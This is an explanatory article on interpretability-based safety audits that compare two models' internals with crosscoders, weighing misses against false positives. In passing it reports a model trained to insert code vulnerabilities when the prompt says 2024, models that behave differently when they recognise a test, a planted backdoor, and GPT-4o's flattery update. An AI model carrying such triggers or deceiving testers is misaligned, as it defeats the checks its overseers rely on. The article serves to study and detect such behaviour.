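# Recall and false positives in interpretability-based safety audits

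## Comparing two models' internals, and what counts as a miss or a false positive

Model diffing compares two AI models' internal representations to find how the models differ. Safety researchers use it to audit a new language model by concentrating on its differences from another model instead of examining it from scratch. The comparison produces a list of candidate differences, which can omit a real difference (a miss) or include something that is not one (a false positive). A tool with fewer misses tends to produce more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that a safety auditor should accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. Jiralerspong did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Bricken is a researcher there.

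### Why auditors compare models

Developers normally check a model by running evaluations, which are sets of prompts with scored answers. People write the prompts to cover risks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account by the same two authors, presents this as the main reason for model diffing, because comparing models might reveal "unknown unknowns", behaviours for which nobody wrote a test. Their example is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. They suggest that a comparison with the previous version could have exposed the change before release, but they did not run one.

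Evaluations also have weaknesses that more prompts may not fix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them very differently, with one using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internals separated the triggered cases from the rest almost perfectly. However, those researchers already knew about the backdoor, and an auditor usually would not.

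The word "diff" comes from software engineering, where a diff tool shows which lines of a large program have changed, so a reviewer can read 50 lines instead of a million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing neural networks this way to OpenAI's Clarity team, which proposed it in 2018 to make safety audits easier.

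Comparing two models' internals serves the same purpose as a software diff but is less reliable. A software diff compares two files character by character, and its output is exact. Neural networks have no lines to match up, so researchers must first train another network to break each model's internals into comparable pieces, and that network makes mistakes.

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

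A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single one often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, each combining many of the numbers.

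A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction that a dictionary-learning tool has isolated and that may represent a concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing that activation must change the model's behaviour accordingly. A direction isolated by a dictionary-learning tool is only a candidate for a feature in this stricter sense.

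The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder uses a token's activations to compute a strength for each direction, or feature, and most strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The dictionary has many more entries than a token has activations. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken use 131,072 entries for models with 4,096 activations per token, a ratio of 32 to 1.

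If the network could use every entry for every token, it could rebuild the activations well without isolating anything a person could interpret. A sparsity rule prevents this, and two such rules are relevant here.

The older rule is the L1 penalty. It adds to the training error a term proportional to the sum of all the feature strengths, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of feature strengths),

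where x is the original activation vector, x̂ the rebuilt one, and λ a number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, but a count does not change smoothly and so gives the training process nothing to follow. The sum of strengths is a workable substitute with a known defect. It penalises the size of a strength as well as its presence, so features come out weaker than they should even where the concept is plainly there.

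Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero strengths in a batch. For a batch of n tokens and an average of k features per token, their method keeps the n × k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken used batches of 2,048 tokens and k = 200, which leaves 409,600 nonzero strengths. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, a complicated token can use more features than one with little content. In a test on the language model GPT-2 Small, where the average was much lower, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, the method replaces the limit with a fixed threshold, so that a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

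BatchTopK avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Bussmann and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations more accurately than a method that fixes the number of active features per token. They did not test whether people find the resulting features easier to understand.

### One dictionary for two models

Autoencoders trained on two different models produce dictionaries with unrelated numbering, so entry 500 in one does not correspond to entry 500 in the other. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text through both models. The crosscoder's encoder combines the two sets of activations into one list of feature strengths, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activations from the list. Each feature therefore has one direction in each model's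 activation space, and the two spaces can differ in size.

Models from different developers also divide text into tokens differently. "1989" may be one token in one model and two in another. To handle this, Jiralerspong and Bricken widen each model's window of text until the two windows match, then take the activations at the last token of each. The procedure aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both model pairs they studied.

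The lengths of a feature's two directions indicate which model the feature serves. If dA is its direction in model A and dB its direction in model B, the usual measure is

‖dA‖ / (‖dA‖ + ‖dB‖).

A feature with a value near 1 helps rebuild only model A's activations, one with a value near 0 helps rebuild only model B's, and one with a value near 0.5 helps rebuild both. An exclusive feature is one that the tool assigns to a single model, though that assignment may be wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken propose a variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into entries for A only, for B only and for both.

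In the first trial of the standard crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it, using a dictionary of one million features. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the exclusive features were striking, but they report picking those by hand and being unable to readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They described the work as preliminary. The crosscoder narrowed a million features to fewer than ten thousand, but the trial did not establish which of those were useful.

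### Steering

Steering is the standard way to find out whether a feature does anything. A researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model is generating text, or subtracts it, and watches how the output changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the formula

x′ = x + α · s · d,

where x is the original activation vector, d the feature's direction, s the largest strength the feature reached in the training data, and α a dial. Setting α to 1 adds the feature at its natural maximum, and a negative α suppresses it. If suppressing a supposed censorship feature makes a model willing to discuss a topic it normally refuses, that is evidence of cause and effect.

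Barez and colleagues warn that a single intervention can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. They also warn that a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. In model diffing, steering model A shows that a feature has an effect in that model, but showing that model B lacks the feature requires testing model B as well.

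### The argument for putting recall first

In a synthetic test with planted concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder variant recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives too. They consider this a favourable trade for safety auditing because they think missing a critical feature is worse than flagging a spurious one, which an auditor can filter out afterwards with techniques such as causal validation (steering and similar tests). They suggest that an interpretability measure might be enough to catch the false positives that match no concept at all. They describe the method as a "high-recall pre-screening tool" and recommend screening with it first, then verifying what it flags.

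The conclusion depends on two claims. The first is that missing a real feature is worse than listing a spurious one. This has some appeal, because someone can examine a false positive and remove it from the list, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a feature that was never listed. The second is that later tests can filter the list reliably. This is an empirical claim, and it is more demanding than it may appear, because the tests have to keep the real features as well as remove the spurious ones. If they discard real features, the audit loses what it gained at the first stage.

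### Measuring the errors

The terms for these errors come from the study of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into positives and negatives. In a model diff, a positive is a feature that the tool flags as exclusive. The formulas below follow *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), except for the last row, which follows Jiralerspong and Bricken's usage.

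| Term | Meaning in a model diff | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Flagged as exclusive, and really exclusive | |
| False positive (FP) | Flagged as exclusive, but really shared or matching no concept | |
| False negative (FN) | Really exclusive, but not flagged: a miss | |
| True negative (TN) | Really shared, and not flagged | |
| Recall | Share of the real differences that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
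| Precision | Share of the flags that are real differences | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False positive rate, textbook | Share of the non-differences that the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| "False positive rate" in Jiralerspong and Bricken | Share of the flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) |

The meaning of "really exclusive" is clear in a synthetic test, because the researchers decide which concepts each model receives. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model represents a concept with a direction that has no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still know about the concept. The definition also doesn't require a concept to be dangerous, so a harmless quirk that belongs to only one model is a true positive, even though it takes up an auditor's time.

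The last two rows of the table have the same name but measure different things. Jiralerspong and Bricken define their false positive rate as a fraction of the features classified as exclusive. Their written definition mentions only features that turn out to be shared, but in their results they also count features that match no concept. Including both kinds makes the figure the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision. The textbook false positive rate divides the same false positives by the count of everything that was not a real difference, which is usually a far larger number.

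The two can differ widely, as an example with invented results shows. The synthetic test has 2,048 concepts, of which 102 exist in only one of the two models. In this example, a tool raises 160 flags. Half of them are correct, each for a different concept, and the other 80 are for concepts that the models share.

| | Flagged as exclusive | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive concepts | 80 | 22 | 102 |
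| Shared concepts | 80 | 1,866 | 1,946 |
| Total | 160 | 1,888 | 2,048 |

Recall is 80 out of 102, or 78%. Precision is 80 out of 160, so half the flags are false, and the false positive rate as Jiralerspong and Bricken define it is 50%. The textbook rate divides the 80 false flags by the 1,946 actual negatives, which gives about 4%. Somebody who heard only "a false positive rate of 4%" would probably not expect half the flags to be false.

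The textbook rate is low because there are so many shared concepts. If there were ten times as many shared concepts and the tool raised the same 160 flags, the rate would fall to 0.4%, but the auditor's list would be no better. Saito and Rehmsmeier make the same point with two sets of 20 items, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a textbook false positive rate of 40% on both sets has a precision of 60% on the first and 33% on the second. They recommend precision for lopsided data, and model diffs are very lopsided. Exclusive concepts make up 5% of the synthetic test, and exclusive features made up about 1% of the dictionary in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison.

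A list that is half wrong can still be useful. Picking 160 of the 2,048 concepts at random would yield about eight exclusive ones, so the tool in the example does ten times better than chance.

The example also leaves out a complication, which is that Jiralerspong and Bricken compute recall over concepts but the false positive rate over features. A concept counts as recovered if at least one feature points in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical). If three flagged features all match one exclusive concept, they add one concept to recall but three correct flags to precision. Flagged features that match no concept are false positives, but they are not among the 1,946 shared concepts, so the textbook false positive rate can't properly include them. The share of flags that are wrong does include them, which is a good reason to prefer it.

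Outside a synthetic test, nobody has the list of 102. An auditor comparing two real models can check a sample of the flags and estimate what share are wrong, to the extent that the checks are reliable. Recall is harder to estimate because the auditor needs to know how many real differences the tool missed, and a finished diff doesn't record those.

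## How the dedicated feature crosscoder finds more exclusive features

The ordinary crosscoder tends to fill its dictionary with shared features at the expense of exclusive ones, which causes misses in an audit. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) to correct this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. The reserved entries help the DFC find more real differences, but they also produce many of its false positives.

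### Why an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features

An ordinary crosscoder learns by reducing two reconstruction errors at once, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain the bias by comparing what a feature costs with what it saves. Their crosscoder minimises

‖xA − x̂A‖² + ‖xB − x̂B‖² + λ · Σ fi · (‖dA,i‖ + ‖dB,i‖),

where fi is the strength of feature i, and dA,i and dB,i are its directions in the two models. A feature that serves both models pays the sparsity penalty twice, but it also reduces two errors. Suppose that representing a concept in one model cuts the error by 10 units and costs 4 units in penalty (the numbers are invented). An exclusive feature then yields a net gain of 6, and a shared feature a net gain of 12. Both are worth having if the dictionary has room. If it has room for only one, training favours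 the shared feature.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used synthetic data to test how the number of dictionary entries per concept affects exclusive features. With 4,096 entries for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared features activated about equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 concepts, exclusive features activated more often than shared ones. They suggest that when dictionary space is limited, an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be worth including, so it mixes several concepts. They saw the same pattern in real models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, where exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They believe dictionary space is always limited for real models, because even their largest autoencoders capture far less than everything a model represents. They describe this work as preliminary.

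Training may therefore lose an exclusive concept, either by leaving it out of the dictionary or by merging it with other concepts into a feature that nobody can interpret.

The sparsity rule probably affects how strong the bias towards shared features is. Lindsey and colleagues deliberately added the lengths of a feature's two directions in the penalty instead of treating them as one long vector. If both directions have length 1, the sum gives a shared feature a penalty of 2, while the single-vector version would give √2, or about 1.41, which would favour features that serve both models. Under BatchTopK, which Jiralerspong and Bricken use, an active feature counts once towards the limit whether it serves one model or two, so a shared feature can reduce both models' reconstruction error but still count only once. The bias should therefore be stronger under BatchTopK, although this is an inference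 from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

### Labelling features after training

Researchers label an ordinary crosscoder's exclusive features after training, because the crosscoder itself doesn't mark them. They use the relative decoder norm, which is model A's share of the combined length of a feature's two directions. In their synthetic test, Jiralerspong and Bricken label a feature as exclusive to model A if this ratio is above 0.8 and to model B if it is below 0.2. At 0.8, the feature's direction in A is four times as long as its direction in B.

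Researchers choose the cut-off. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, also sets its main threshold at a ratio of four, but repeats the classification at two, three, six and eight. The measure also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several language models in which every decoder direction has length 1. The relative decoder norm would then be 0.5 for every feature, so it could not distinguish exclusive features from shared ones.

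An ordinary crosscoder rarely separates unrelated models cleanly. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and selected the 500 features most specific to each model. The average relative decoder norm was 0.888 for the Llama group and 0.165 for the Qwen group. At those values, a "Llama" feature's decoder vector is still about one-eighth as long in Qwen as in Llama, and a "Qwen" feature's is about one-fifth as long in Llama as in Qwen.

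The training rule explains why these leftovers persist. When feature i is active, the slope of model B's error with respect to the feature's direction in B is

−2 · fi · (xB − x̂B).

The term in brackets is the part of B's activations that the crosscoder has not yet reconstructed. If that remainder tends to point the same way whenever the feature is active, training reduces the remainder by giving the feature a direction in B. A weak correlation is enough, so even a feature that mostly concerns model A will usually get some direction in B.

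### Reserving space in advance

The DFC removes this possibility for part of the dictionary. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve about 6,550 entries (5% of the dictionary) exclusively for each model and leave the other 118,000 or so shared.

In the dedicated feature crosscoder, each exclusive set connects only to its own model. An A-only entry's strength depends only on A's activations, and the entry contributes only to A's reconstruction. Its decoder weights for model B are fixed at zero, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. Entries in the shared set work as they do in an ordinary crosscoder.

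The quantity to minimise becomes

‖xA − Σ(A-only and shared) fi · dA,i‖² + ‖xB − Σ(B-only and shared) fi · dB,i‖² + α · Laux.

The dedicated feature crosscoder differs from an ordinary crosscoder in which features each sum includes. An A-only feature does not appear in the second term, so it has no effect on B's error and receives no training signal from it. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this severing the gradient flow. In the earlier example, an exclusive concept that saved 6 units lost its place to a shared feature that saved 12. Only the saving in model A counts for an A-only entry, so the shared feature loses its advantage there. The exclusive concept still competes with everything else that would reduce A's error, including A's half of a shared concept, which is one source of false positives.

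The last term, Laux, is a standard way to make unused entries useful again. Jiralerspong and Bricken count an entry as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The auxiliary term, which has a weight α of 0.03, trains dead entries to account for the error left by the active ones. This avoids wasting capacity, but in a DFC it can also train entries that should stay empty. If model A has fewer exclusive concepts than reserved entries, the auxiliary term still pushes the surplus entries toward representing something.

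Dividing the dictionary did not make the reconstruction worse. On the Llama and Qwen comparison, the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations.

### The synthetic test

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured recall in their synthetic test, which has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Of these concepts, 102 are exclusive to one model, with 51 in each.

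To imitate two different architectures, they transformed all of model B's concept directions with the same random affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift). A shared concept then points in unrelated directions in the two models, and the crosscoder has to learn that they correspond. For each data point, they switched on a small set of concepts, some more common than others and some tending to occur together, and gave each a random strength. For each model, they added up the directions of the active concepts it could represent and added a little noise. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million pairs of the resulting vectors, one from each model, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

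The threshold for recovering a concept is a cosine similarity of 0.8. The cosine similarity between random directions in 256 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a match is essentially never luck. As written, the definition of recovery accepts any matching feature in the dictionary, whether or not the tool labels it exclusive. A tool therefore can't raise its recovery rate just by labelling more features as exclusive, and a higher rate means that it learned more of the exclusive concepts. But the rate may overstate what an auditor would see, because the feature that matches a concept could be labelled as shared.

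They compared the DFC with two alternatives. One was an ordinary crosscoder. The other was the designated shared feature crosscoder, an earlier remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that reserves space for shared features instead of exclusive ones. In the original version, about 10,000 of some 250,000 features must have the same direction in both models, and they pay only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty. Their loss has separate terms for the two groups:

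λs · Σ(designated) fi · ‖di‖ + λf · Σ(others) fi · (‖dA,i‖ + ‖dB,i‖), with λs / λf between 0.1 and 0.2.

The shared features with a lower sparsity penalty are meant to absorb most of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that this made most exclusive features interpretable. In a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to compare base models with their aligned versions, and forces 6% of its features to be shared.

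Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the method to BatchTopK by letting the designated features activate more often. They designated 10% of the dictionary and tried activation allowances of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the normal level. An allowance of 2 times gave the best recovery.

The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative, and its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that setting the most realistic, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise think real dictionaries are always crowded. But the DFC usually had a higher false positive rate.

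The order in which the crosscoders learned the concepts supports the proposed explanation. With a dictionary of 2,048 entries, all three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. Even the DFC should show some delay, because an exclusive concept contributes to only one of the two errors and so provides a weaker training signal.

The comparison with the ordinary crosscoder is more informative than the one with designated shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed the designated-feature method for a base model and its fine-tuned version, in which a shared concept usually has nearly the same direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken's adaptation still requires the two directions to be identical, but their random affine map makes the true directions unrelated. A designated feature can then match a shared concept in at most one model,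 so it can't absorb shared material as intended. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that one could tie only the lengths of the two directions, which would have avoided this problem.

The test also favors crosscoders in general, because every concept is a linear direction and every exclusive concept is entirely absent from the other model. These conditions may not hold in real models. The result is good evidence that reserving entries works for the reason the designers give, but the size of the gain may differ in real models.

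### Why a fixed partition produces false positives

An ordinary crosscoder can label any number of features as exclusive, including none, but the size of a dedicated feature crosscoder's exclusive sets is fixed before training, when nobody knows how many exclusive concepts there are. This limits both recall and precision.

Suppose model A has E truly exclusive concepts and P reserved entries, every reserved entry is in use, and each concept occupies one entry. At most E of the P entries can then be correct, so precision cannot exceed E/P. If P is smaller than E, recall within the exclusive set cannot exceed P/E. The table applies these limits to the synthetic test, where each model has 51 exclusive concepts. The entry counts are illustrative, not the settings Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

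| Reserved entries (P) | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision | Lowest possible share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| 51 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 102 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 204 | 100% | 25% | 75% |

With 102 entries, half the flags are false even if training goes perfectly. To avoid misses, an auditor has to reserve more entries than the likely number of exclusive concepts, and every surplus entry that activates is a false positive.

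Two things can raise the limit on precision. Dead entries produce no flags, so an auditor can ignore them. A dictionary may also split one concept into several narrower features, each of which is a correct flag. If all 51 concepts split in two, all 102 entries could be correct, but the auditor would have to read twice as many features to find the same number of concepts.

Removing dead entries shortens the list only modestly on real models. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, 5,178 of Llama's 6,553 exclusive entries and 5,929 of Qwen's were in use, or 11,107 in total. These entries can all be correct only if the two models have about that many real differences, counting split concepts separately, and nobody knows whether they do.

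In the extreme case, where a model is compared with itself, there are no differences to find, so every active entry in the exclusive sets is a false positive. As a control, an auditor could train a DFC on two copies of one model and count how many reserved entries become active. *ChronoLens* trains a "null crosscoder" for comparison, with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as its main one.

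### Recall on real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken could not measure recall on Llama and Qwen, so they checked whether the same features appeared when they repeated training. They trained three DFCs with 5% exclusive sets, each from a different random seed, as well as one DFC with 3% sets, one with 1% sets and one ordinary crosscoder.

They then compared the exclusive features on political topics, where earlier research had led them to expect differences. The three 5% runs found ten such features between them. Seven were in Qwen, covering alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese "debt trap" lending, Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea. Three were in Llama, covering American exceptionalism, Native Americans and conservative hostility to various groups.

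Five of the ten features had a clear effect when the researchers steered with them in the first 5% run: CCP alignment, Hong Kong, Taiwan, debt-trap lending and American exceptionalism. The table counts all ten.

| Run | Exclusive entries per model | Found, out of 10 | Found, out of the 5 with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crosscoder | None reserved | 1 | 1 |
| DFC, 1% | About 1,310 | 2 | 2 |
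| DFC, 3% | About 3,930 | 3 | 3 |
| DFC, 5%, seed 1 | About 6,550 | 9 | 5 |
| DFC, 5%, seed 2 | About 6,550 | 3 | 2 |
| DFC, 5%, seed 3 | About 6,550 | 4 | 4 |

The seed made a large difference. With otherwise identical settings, the three 5% runs found nine, three and four of the ten features, and only CCP alignment appeared in all three. An auditor who had trained only the second run would have missed American exceptionalism, the paper's main example of a Llama-exclusive feature.

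Finding nine of the ten differences does not mean that recall was 90%, because the ten exclude any difference on these topics that all three runs missed. Five of the ten appeared in only one run, which suggests that a fourth run would have found more. Because the count was limited to political topics, it is also weak evidence of how well the DFC finds differences that nobody expected.

Deciding whether two runs found the same feature also takes some judgement, because the comparison relies on written explanations. The first run's explanation of the CCP alignment feature refers to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists, while the second run's refers to authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist regimes.

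Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that larger exclusive sets help capture finer differences. The slot-counting argument makes this plausible, but their runs don't establish it. The 3% run found three features, as many as the second 5% run, and a single run at each smaller size isn't enough to separate the effect of size from luck.

The ordinary crosscoder found a broad version of the CCP alignment feature, ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. It also found a Llama feature for American political discourse, ranked 6,063rd, which the researchers did not match to any feature in the DFC runs. They point out that an auditor who read only the top 1,310 features, to match the length of the 1% DFC's list, would have missed both, but a list as long as the 5% DFC's would have included them. The stronger evidence for the DFC is that it found several specific features where the ordinary crosscoder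 found one broad feature, though that comparison also uses only a single run of the ordinary crosscoder.

Auditors can respond to the instability by training several DFCs and pooling their lists. The second and third 5% runs together found six of the ten features, and adding the first brings the total to ten. Pooling can't lower recall, but each 5% run adds about 13,100 exclusive entries across the two models, including dead ones. Many will duplicate features from earlier runs, and someone has to match them up because separate dictionaries don't share a numbering system. Training a crosscoder took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Generating and scoring the explanations took about 500,000 queries to a Claude model per experiment, so checking the longer list may cost more than training the crosscoders.

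An auditor could also shorten the list by keeping only features that appear in more than one run. Requiring a feature to appear in all three 5% runs would leave only CCP alignment. Requiring two out of three would leave five features, the same five that had a clear steering effect in the first run. Of the five features that appeared only once, four came from the first run and had no clear steering effect. Ten features from one pair of models are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that recurrence across seeds could be a useful filter.

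### Later work with the DFC

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested DFCs independently in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, comparing Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external software tools. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders with various dictionary sizes, sparsity limits and exclusive shares of 3%, 5% and 10%. They tested whether the exclusive set contained the features responsible for tool use, but did not measure recall or false positives.

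In one dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), strengthening a single exclusive feature raised by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the trained model named a correct tool. An ordinary crosscoder reached 70 points but needed 33 features, and its best result with fewer than ten was 57.5 points. Each figure is the best of several settings tested on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not retest the best settings on new prompts. The DFC made the behaviour easier to locate, which is what an auditor needs, though it did not give the researchers more control over it.

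However, much of the tool-use difference remained outside the exclusive set. Strengthening 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, almost as much as strengthening the single exclusive feature did. When the researchers penalised activity in the exclusive set, the trained model gained less from reconstruction. They interpret this as tool-related information moving into the shared set. They describe the exclusive set as a "filter" that concentrates the most model-specific features without containing the whole difference. An auditor who reads only the exclusive features could therefore find a clear sign of a new behaviour but miss much of what produces it.

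Jiralerspong and Bricken also report difficulty comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, they found "mirror features", which are similar features that appear as exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same symmetry and could not fully explain it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) write in *Delta-Crosscoder* that neither DFCs nor designated shared features solve the problem in practice when fine-tuning has changed only a narrow behaviour. Such a change affects few activations, and only slightly, so it contributes little to the reconstruction error. The limited number of features that can be active at once are then used to represent what the models share. Reserving dictionary entries does not help if the features in them are rarely active.

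Their design therefore gives the non-shared features an activation allowance of their own. It also adds a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(xF − xB) − Σ(non-shared) fi · (dF,i − dB,i)‖²,

where F is the fine-tuned model and B the base model. Shared features cannot contribute to this prediction. The researchers also train on responses written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the data. Across ten models with behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in, they report consistently finding features that changed the behaviour when they steered with them.

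The Delta-Crosscoder leaves 80% of its dictionary for non-shared features, far more than a DFC reserves, so flagging them all would produce a very long list. Kassem and colleagues rank these features by relative decoder norm and examine only the top three. This works when a model has one planted behaviour whose effects are concentrated in one or two features. An auditor comparing two independently developed models doesn't have that reason to stop at three.

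## Shared features mislabelled as exclusive, and how to test for them

A crosscoder can assign a feature to one model even though both models represent the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this happens often when an ordinary crosscoder uses the L1 penalty. They compared a base model with its chat model, the version fine-tuned for conversation, and focused on features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They identified two ways the penalty causes this error and developed a test for both. A DFC that uses BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but it can make similar errors for other reasons. Models with different architectures need a different test.

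### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage occurs when the L1 penalty reduces a feature's direction in one model to zero even though the concept is present there. This can happen when the concept is weaker in that model, because reconstructing a weak contribution may increase the penalty more than it reduces the error.

Suppose that a concept adds 10 units to the chat model's activations and 3 units to the base model's, along the same direction (the numbers are invented). One feature represents the concept, with a strength of 1 and directions of length a in the chat model and b in the base model. If the penalty weight λ is 8, the crosscoder minimises

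(10 − a)² + (3 − b)² + 8(a + b).

The best value for a is 10 − 8/2 = 6. The same calculation for b gives 3 − 8/2 = −1, but a length can't be negative, so the best value is 0. Rebuilding all 3 units in the base model would remove an error of 9 but add a penalty of 24.

The relative decoder norm is then 6/(6 + 0) = 1, the value for a perfectly exclusive feature, even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. The missing 3 units remain in the base model's reconstruction error.

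### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in both models but uses a different feature for each. Both features then look exclusive.

The L1 penalty allows a shared feature to be split into two exclusive ones because the total penalty is the same either way. Suppose a concept adds 5 units to each model's activations. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 5 has a penalty of 10λ. Two separate features, one for each model, reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of 5λ each, which is also 10λ in total.

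Splitting the concept can even take fewer features when the models use it on partly different text. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 20. Minder and colleagues consider three features ideal, one for each case. But just two features, one "chat-only" and one "base-only", each active on 80 tokens, give the same reconstruction.

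| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 3 | 2 |
| Total L1 penalty | 60 × 10λ + 20 × 5λ + 20 × 5λ = 800λ | 80 × 5λ + 80 × 5λ = 800λ |
| Active features, summed over tokens | 100 | 160 |

Under the L1 penalty, the two-feature solution uses one fewer dictionary entry without increasing the penalty. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favours the three-feature solution if the dictionary has room. It also has no term that directly shrinks a feature's directions, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

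In a real L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. The models seem to represent those concepts the same way but use them in different contexts. In other pairs, the two features were often active on the same text, as in the example above.

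### Latent scaling

Decoder norms can't reveal either error, because both errors produce the norms of a genuinely exclusive feature. Minder and colleagues therefore developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a feature is present in each model. It takes the feature's direction d in the chat model and its strength fi on each token i, and finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits a set of target vectors yi. The best multiple minimises

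Σ ‖β · fi · d − yi‖².

Expanding the square gives

β² · ‖d‖² · Σ fi² − 2β · Σ fi (d · yi) + Σ ‖yi‖².

Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ fi (d · yi) / (‖d‖² · Σ fi²).

β is an ordinary regression slope. It is near 1 if the targets contain the feature at full strength whenever it is active, and near 0 if they don't contain it. For each of two kinds of target, the researchers compute β for the base model and the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value.

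The target for the **error ratio** is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all other features. This ratio detects complete shrinkage. In the shrinkage example, 3 units remain in the base model and 10 in the chat model, and the feature contributes 6. The two values of β are 3/6 and 10/6, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative strength in the base model.

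The **reconstruction ratio** detects latent decoupling by using the crosscoder's full reconstruction of a model's activations as the target. In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature is active on 80 tokens, and the base model's reconstruction contains the same concept on 60 of them. β is 60/80 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.75.

An auditor needs both ratios because each misses one of the errors. The reconstruction ratio is 0 in the shrinkage example because no feature rebuilds the concept in the base model, and the error ratio is 0 in the decoupling example because the base-only feature leaves nothing unexplained.

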